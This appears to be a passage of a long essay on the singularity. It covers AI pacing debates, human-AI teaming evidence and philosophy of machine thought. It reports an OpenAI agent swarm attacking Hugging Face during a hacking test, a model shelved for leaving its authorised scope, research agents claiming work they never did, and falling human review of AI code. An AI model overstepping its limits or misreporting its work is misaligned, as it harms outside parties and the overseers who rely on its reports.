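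In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

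Between these pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

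- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

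He did not want training to stop. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because models at the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold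 back Chinese AI.

Whether restraint is useless depends on what a laboratory gains by racing alone. The table gives made-up scores for a laboratory with one rival. A laboratory that races alone wins the prize safely in the second row, but in the third it risks losing control of what it builds.

| This laboratory | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | 3 | 0 |
| Races, and winning is safe | 4 | 1 |
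| Races, and winning is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If winning is safe, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, and Vinge is right. If winning is dangerous, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival paces with probability q, pacing scores 3q on average and racing scores 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pacing is better when q is above one half. With five rivals deciding independently, and one of them racing enough to end the arrangement, each would have to be about 87 per cent likely to pace for pacing to be the better choice.

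The evaluators matter in this second case because they give each laboratory reason to believe that the others are pacing. But someone who is sure that the race cannot stop puts q near zero and races, which helps make the prediction come true. Fisher and Severini make the related argument in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in AI's transformative power itself creates pressure to be first.

Useful technology has not always advanced. In his 2024 essay, Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the inventions whose effects were greatly reduced by regulation or misplaced fear, although he also writes that the basic development of AI seems inevitable. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, as Vinge would have expected of an agreement without inspections.

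The pauses of 2026 disprove only the strongest form of the claim that AI development is inevitable. Companies stopped work because their own systems had escaped control, which threatened them directly, and the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks. No laboratory has yet given up a long lead for an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it can be built safely. He proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also conceded that a company trying to lead the field in safety accelerates the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the resulting safety standards, which he considers woefully inadequate, do not justify this acceleration.

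### The vocabulary reaches the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

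Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised in the accord. Each would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Under its terms, the steps may later become law. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

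The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he thought the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. Trump's science adviser has sixty days to propose a better one. The new name comes from the idea of thinking machines, but the order justifies it with the promise of smarter people, saying that these systems "amplify human ingenuity".

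### Faith, eugenics and salesmanship

Some critics object to the belief itself. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was among the first inside the industry to do so. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", which includes the expectation that computers will soon become the masters of matter and life. He compared it to religious teaching about the end of the world. He also worried that people who believe in clever machines lower their own standards to make the machines look clever.

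Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told Streitfeld that the believers want eternal life without having to believe in God. He makes a more substantial argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), that when people imagine a technology far enough from anything they have, they cannot say what its limits are, so no claim about it can be proved wrong. This applies well to Vinge's strong superhumanity, about which almost nothing can be inferred, but poorly to Altman's forecast of robots for 2027, which anyone will be able to check.

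Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people" in a 2016 talk. He disputed the premises and also recommended looking at the belief from outside. As he described them, its followers imagine building something that works just like a god, and they come to think their own small group will decide the fate of the universe. He thought an outsider could count this against the belief without refuting every step of the argument.

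Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). It groups together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traces their shared ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. The link is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But the bundle includes people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it, so membership is a poor guide to what anyone thinks should happen.

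They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge against a stated load but cannot test a machine meant to do everything in the same way, because nobody can list the conditions under which it must work. They conclude that companies should build systems with defined purposes.

Other critics ask who benefits. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that visions of AI and space settlement let technology billionaires present the growth of their companies as a moral duty. In a 2025 piece in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as a political story that gives the people who tell it authority over the future and distracts from AI's present effects on work and privacy. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords* (2026) says more bluntly that many of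 Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

The companies have a commercial reason to warn about the power of AI, because the warnings also advertise it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace. But the belief cannot have started as advertising, since Altman and Musk were writing about the danger before OpenAI existed. Shelving a finished model to promote it would also be expensive. The founders may well be sincere and still emphasise whichever of their beliefs helps to raise money.

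### An idea's origin and its truth

Even if this criticism were entirely fair, it would not show that the singularity is false. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky associated with the original Russian cosmists, whose founder wanted science to raise the dead, yet engineers still use the equation he published in 1903 to calculate how much fuel a rocket needs.

Where an idea came from matters more when the evidence for it is somebody's word. If a founder expects AGI by 2028 based on his own judgement, it is reasonable to ask what he hoped for before he looked at the evidence. Kelly once suggested testing for such hopes by checking whether people predict that the singularity will come just before they expect to die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found no such pattern, though both worked for institutes that took superintelligence seriously. They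 did find that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which looks more like habit than faith or evidence. The laboratories' recent predictions break that habit, with dates only a few years away. Either new results or a change of fashion could explain the shift.

Showing that belief drove the spending requires finding investments that the evidence of the time cannot explain. DeepMind's first funding in 2010 is one example. The hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres are harder to judge, because companies led by doubters are spending too. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking", in a year when Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres. But OpenAI, which did expect AGI, was one of Microsoft's biggest customers, so its plans may explain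 part of that spending.

Executives' stated reasons also differ. Pichai made an ordinary business argument in July 2024, telling investors that the risk of spending too little was far greater than the risk of spending too much, partly because Google could use the equipment for other things. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be worse if superintelligence came early. His reasoning depends on the threshold. If reaching it first would be worth $100 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of doing so has an expected value of $1 trillion, well above $200 billion. Sales figures cannot refute this calculation, because the size of the prize is an assumption. If revenue disappointed for a long time, a company following Pichai's reasoning would cut its spending, while one following Zuckerberg's would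 continue.

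## Do people with machines stay ahead of machines alone?

Most of this money is going into thinking machines rather than better tools for people. Vinge called augmentation the easier road because a person starts with abilities that machines lack. But augmentation remains viable only while a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Beating an unaided person isn't enough, because someone who only copied a superior machine's answers would do that too.

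### Chess

Chess has the longest record on this question. In 1993 Vinge hoped that chess tournaments for human-computer teams would help augmentation research as much as letting computers into tournaments had helped chess programming. Garry Kasparov tried something similar in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer in a match in León. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The León match ended 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

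In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several programs on three ordinary computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credits their skill at directing the programs to examine the right positions deeply. He adds that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

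One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, and the teams' lead was small by 2014. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42 in a freestyle contest that year. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least that large would still have appeared about three times in ten.

Since then the human contribution seems to have vanished. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours, without studying any human games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Correspondence chess is a more direct test, because players have days for each move and may use any program they like. At the top level they now draw nearly all their games. Either people can no longer improve on the programs' moves, or the programs play so well that there is almost nothing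 left to improve. Either way, the human partner adds very little. Licklider's "interim" of partnership lasted perhaps fifteen to twenty years in chess, counting from Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997.

A human partner can also do harm. Suppose a program chooses correctly between two moves 90 times in 100, and its partner overrules it ten times. If the partner overrules at random, nine right choices become wrong and one wrong choice becomes right, so the score falls to 82. To break even, half of the overruled choices must be mistakes, so the partner has to find mistakes five times as often as chance would. If the program is right 99 times in 100, the partner has to find them fifty times as often as chance would.

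### Deciding and creating

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT looked for the same effect across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as a fraction of the normal spread in scores.

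On average, people working with AI scored higher than people alone by 0.64 of that spread, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 74th percentile. But they scored 0.23 of that spread lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to have been raised by chance.

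People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment people identified species of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent alone, people 55 and the two together 69, evidently because the people couldn't tell when to trust the AI.

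The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and machines lowered performance on tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, and the gain there was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the systems studied also predate ChatGPT.

Medical trials have since repeated the three-way comparison with language models. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 augmented the doctors in the everyday sense, but there is no sign that they improved on its answers.

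Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Many left out details that the model needed, so some of the loss came from the conversation, and a better interface might reduce it. Both trials tested models released in 2023 or 2024, so they don't directly measure what doctors or patients would add to a system of 2026.

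### Programming

Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first, and researchers have now measured programmers' gains from AI more closely than anyone else's. Earlier trials on artificial exercises had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster, but a 2025 trial on real work found that it slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly assigned whether AI was allowed for each task. With the tools of February to June 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

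METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 per cent less, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without it. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks, so METR thinks the real gain is larger.

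Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. People use some of the time they save to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor project. METR's staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR (2026) also analysed records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent in January. It calculated that they completed the tasks they gave the agent between 1.5 and 13 times faster, and treated this as an upper bound on their real gain.

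The best evidence from ordinary work is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to double finished code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number of changes submitted per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025. After allowing for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

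The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them indistinguishable from zero. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. The code changes grew larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. AI helped much more in newer code than in code from before 2022, where the gain was too small to be sure of. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, complicated projects they already knew well.

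These studies of programmers suggest that AI was helping them more by early 2026 than in early 2025. None of the studies included a machine working alone, so they can't show how much the people still added.

The number of code changes at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. Much of the human review may have been adding little, or the harm may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

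Projects outside the company show a similar but less clear pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects are closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it.

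### Research

Machines working alone still fall clearly short in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet published. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

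The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the paper's reviewer called a "huge leap". The other had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

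A person might have helped most when the agents received criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. When told that an experiment was too small, a researcher might have redesigned it or started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they think runaway self-improvement is unlikely. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same ways, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result.

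A larger test in the natural and computational sciences points in the same direction. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful one would have to establish. Nine leading agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. A single discrepancy was enough to fail the honesty check, and 114 papers failed it, often because they claimed work that the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model to pass the check on any paper, passed it on 11 of 15. Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so another judge needs to confirm its lead over the other agents.

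People had already done an important part of the work in both tests by choosing a question worth answering and, in the second, by defining success. Neither test had a team of a person and an AI attempt the same questions, so we don't know how much better a team would do. But for now the person almost certainly adds something, because scientists regularly publish papers that meet the standard the agents missed, and they can use the same agents for the engineering.

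### The human bottleneck

Even where people improve the work, they limit its speed. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a person has to do 20 of them at human speed. If a machine does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, they take 8, and the whole job takes 28. That is about 3.6 times as fast. If the machine were infinitely fast, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never run more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to computers with many processors. If h is the human share of the job and k is the machine's speed-up on the rest, then

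overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

| Human share | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The need for human work severely limits augmentation as a route to the singularity. A loop like Engelbart's can keep improving its tools, but if a fifth of each round still has to happen at human speed, the rounds will never come more than five times as fast as they did at the start. A company can get more done by hiring people to supervise additional projects, but it has to find and train each of them, whereas it can copy a program. The software company could not add reviewers fast enough to keep up with the code.

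The same arithmetic gives firms a reason to remove the person. When the machine is twice as fast as a person, doubling its speed raises the overall speed-up from 1.7 to 2.5, while halving the human share of the work raises it only to 1.8. When the machine is ten times as fast as a person, the person accounts for 20 of the remaining 28 hours, so halving the human share helps more. It raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3, while making the machine another ten times faster raises it only to 4.8. As machines improve, managers who want to finish sooner will look more to reducing the human part of the job.

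Whether it is worth removing the person depends on how hard mistakes are to fix. The machine alone would take 10 hours to do the job, instead of the team's 28. If failures are obvious at once and the firm can run the job again, the machine could fail 64 per cent of the time and still finish as quickly on average as the team. But if a hidden failure takes the equivalent of 1,000 hours to put right, a rise of two percentage points in the failure rate would outweigh the 18 hours saved. Firms therefore have good reason to drop human review of routine code changes, but much less reason to drop it for changes to payment systems.

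People's share of the work can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. The software company's target counted finished changes, so a reviewer helped to meet it by approving a change without comment and slowed progress towards it by spending an hour finding a subtle flaw. The company's official measure recorded the extra speed but not the loss of human attention.

### Which tasks still reward a partner

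The evidence comes from tasks ranging from a game with fixed rules to original research, and the systems tested differ widely in age.

| Task | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs of 2005 to 2014 | Teams at first ahead of programs, later only slightly |
| Chess | Programs since about 2017 | Little or no sign of a human contribution |
| Decisions in experiments | Mostly before ChatGPT | Teams on average worse than the better partner alone |
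| Managing patients' care | GPT-4, released in 2023 | Doctors with AI level with AI alone |
| Programming | Tools of early 2025 to April 2026 | Experienced developers slower with AI in the 2025 trial, probably faster since; AI alone not compared |
| Open-ended research | Models of 2026 | AI alone below expert standard; teams not compared |

Machines caught up first in tasks where a clear result shows whether they were right. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the outcomes. An agent doing research does not yet have a comparable signal that its question has become dull or that its experiment was too small to settle anything.

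That could change if machines learned to judge research reliably. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could use such a judge to train better AI researchers, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted one, but that doesn't show it could judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

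## Must a machine truly think to bring about a singularity?

All of these tests scored what the machines produced, and none asked whether a chess program knows that it is playing chess. But Streitfeld described the second route to the singularity as computers that "truly think", which suggests something more than good results. The phrase can mean at least four things:

- The machine performs intellectual tasks, such as proving a theorem or designing a circuit.
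- It understands what it is doing, so the symbols it handles mean something to it.
- It has goals of its own, beyond the ones people give it.
- It is conscious, which means that it has experiences.

Suppose a program takes the design of a computer chip and returns a better one. Engineers build the new chip and run the program on it to design the next one. If each round makes the next one easier, the chips improve faster and faster, even though the program can't hold a conversation and has no desires or experiences. A small piece of this loop already exists, since Google has used a program called AlphaChip to lay out parts of its AI chips since 2020.

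Good's argument requires only the first of these meanings, since it treats designing machines as one more intellectual task. Vinge's argument for acceleration requires only something that can run "what if" simulations faster than people do, although he wrote of "awake" computers and "self-aware machines". Goals matter more to his claim that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, because a program without goals could remain a tool however intelligent it became.

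The loop needs a direction, but people can supply it, and even an assigned goal can have results nobody intended. When OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its only objective was to solve a test of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. Investigators can explain the break-in without deciding whether the software wanted anything for itself.

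### Turing's replacement for the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

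In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. This took about 75 years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

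The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. We can't be sure that other people think either, but we avoid endless argument by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet said "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well. The machine answers, "It wouldn't scan." Teachers use such questions to catch students who have learned something parrot-fashion, and Turing thought Jefferson would accept the same evidence from a machine. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think it had to be explained before deciding whether machines can think.

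The game tests a different ability from the one a singularity requires. The imaginary chip designer would lose at once, and GPT-4.5 won without an intelligence explosion following. Turing acknowledged that a machine might think in its own way and still fail. His reply to the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought is closer to what Good's argument requires. He said that a machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

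### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could pass Turing's test and understand nothing. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rules tell him which shapes to copy out in response to the shapes he receives, and they are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

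The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole room might, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outside the room, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that a second mind that does understand Chinese would then be running inside his head. Philosophers haven't settled this, partly because the two sides start from different intuitions about what such a large set of rules could do.

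Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, for a better chip, and Searle copies out shapes and passes back a design that works. Doing this by hand could take him longer than the age of the universe, but a computer could follow the same rules quickly. Searle accepts that the answers are good and disputes only whether anything in the room understands them. Even if he is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen. Chalmers says that systems with superintelligent outputs would have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they are conscious.

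In 1993 Vinge wrote that if either Searle or Penrose was right, we might never see a singularity, because people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware. That doesn't follow from Searle's argument, which places no limit on what a program can design. Vinge may have missed this because he treated runaway improvement and the machine's "waking up" as one event.

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers will not rise up against us because they have no beliefs or desires. But a chess program with no desire to win, in Searle's sense, still makes moves that reliably lead to a win, and this is what matters to its opponent.

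Searle's argument is a more serious problem for the merger. Kurzweil expects most of a person's thinking to move to computers in the cloud. If Searle is right, the programs there would supply answers without understanding them. The person might become far more capable, but their mind wouldn't expand as Kurzweil promises.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose does argue for a limit on what a computer can do. His argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can write a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false. Sound rules never prove anything false, so they cannot prove this statement, which means it is true.

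Penrose applied this to human reasoning in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning follows some fixed set of rules, as a computer's does.
2. She can see that the rules are sound, so she can see that their Gödel statement is true.
3. The rules cannot prove that statement.
4. Her reasoning therefore goes beyond the rules, and the same would be true of any other set.

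Most critics attack the second step. Gödel's proof shows that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but the mathematician has no way to know that they are. Rules that described a human brain would be far too long for her to check. Since people contradict themselves, the rules might not even be consistent.

Turing answered an earlier form of the argument in 1950. He noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine, since another might answer it correctly.

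Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more interesting, though most readers had ignored it. In this argument, a mathematician supposes that she is a certain machine, adds that supposition to her existing beliefs, and finds a Gödel statement for the enlarged set, without needing to inspect any rules. Chalmers replied that the problem comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine.

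If Penrose were right, no ordinary computer could surpass people in every intellectual activity, and the explosion Good described could not start on one. Penrose thought everyday understanding depended on the same uncomputable ability, so he would expect a computer that designs machines to lack it too. His opponents can reply that engineers might build a machine that uses whatever physical process gives brains the ability, as Chalmers suggested. They can also reply that designing better machines might not require the ability, since a computer can test whether a new chip runs faster.

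The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results do not refute Penrose, because Olympiad problems have proofs that follow ordinary formal rules, and he never denied that a computer could find such proofs. If his argument fails, it fails at the second step.

### Would a mind emerge from scale?

Some people who expected machines to think hoped that thinking would appear once a system grew large enough, without anyone designing it. Vinge imagined researchers protesting afterwards that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He wrote that with computers built into everything, it might seem as if all our artifacts had suddenly awakened. He compared the internet to Lynn Margulis's picture of the living world as a data processor, except that the internet was a million times faster and had millions of intelligent agents, its users.

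The "global brain" in Streitfeld's article is an older version of this hope. The British writer Peter Russell popularised the phrase in a 1982 book. He noted that the human cortex has roughly ten billion neurons and suggested that a similar number of connected people might form a mind of a higher order.

Biology gives little support to the idea that a mind needs only a large number of parts. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. About four-fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, yet people born without one are still conscious. How the parts connect evidently matters a lot. But the scientific community already outperforms all its members without having any experience of its own. A network of people and computers could do the same, and that would be enough for Vinge's singularity.

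Large language models revived the question in a testable form. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then improved sharply.

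Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose the right answer has ten digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily as the model grows. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, the model's chance of passing is its chance on a single digit raised to the tenth power.

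| Chance for each digit | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column shows steady progress, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that, on a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gave credit for near misses. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition programs by scoring them in the same way. The mistake was to interpret a sudden change in the score as a sudden change in the model. The measurements were accurate, although Streitfeld attributed the jumps to "errors in measurement".

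This explains many of the jumps, but they are still important because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A chip with one wrong connection, for example, may be useless. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even under measures that gave partial credit, until their general ability to predict text passed a certain point.

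By 2025 researchers were studying the causes of sudden jumps in model performance as well as the jumps themselves. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. Some runs acquired a skill and others did not, so an apparent threshold could reflect a change in the odds of success. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a jump in a score should count as emergence only with evidence that the model had reorganised itself internally and found a simpler way to represent the problem. Researchers still use the word in both senses. Neither sense involves consciousness, and nobody has shown that a model that suddenly learns to add gains anything beyond that skill.

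### From awake machines to billion-dollar companies

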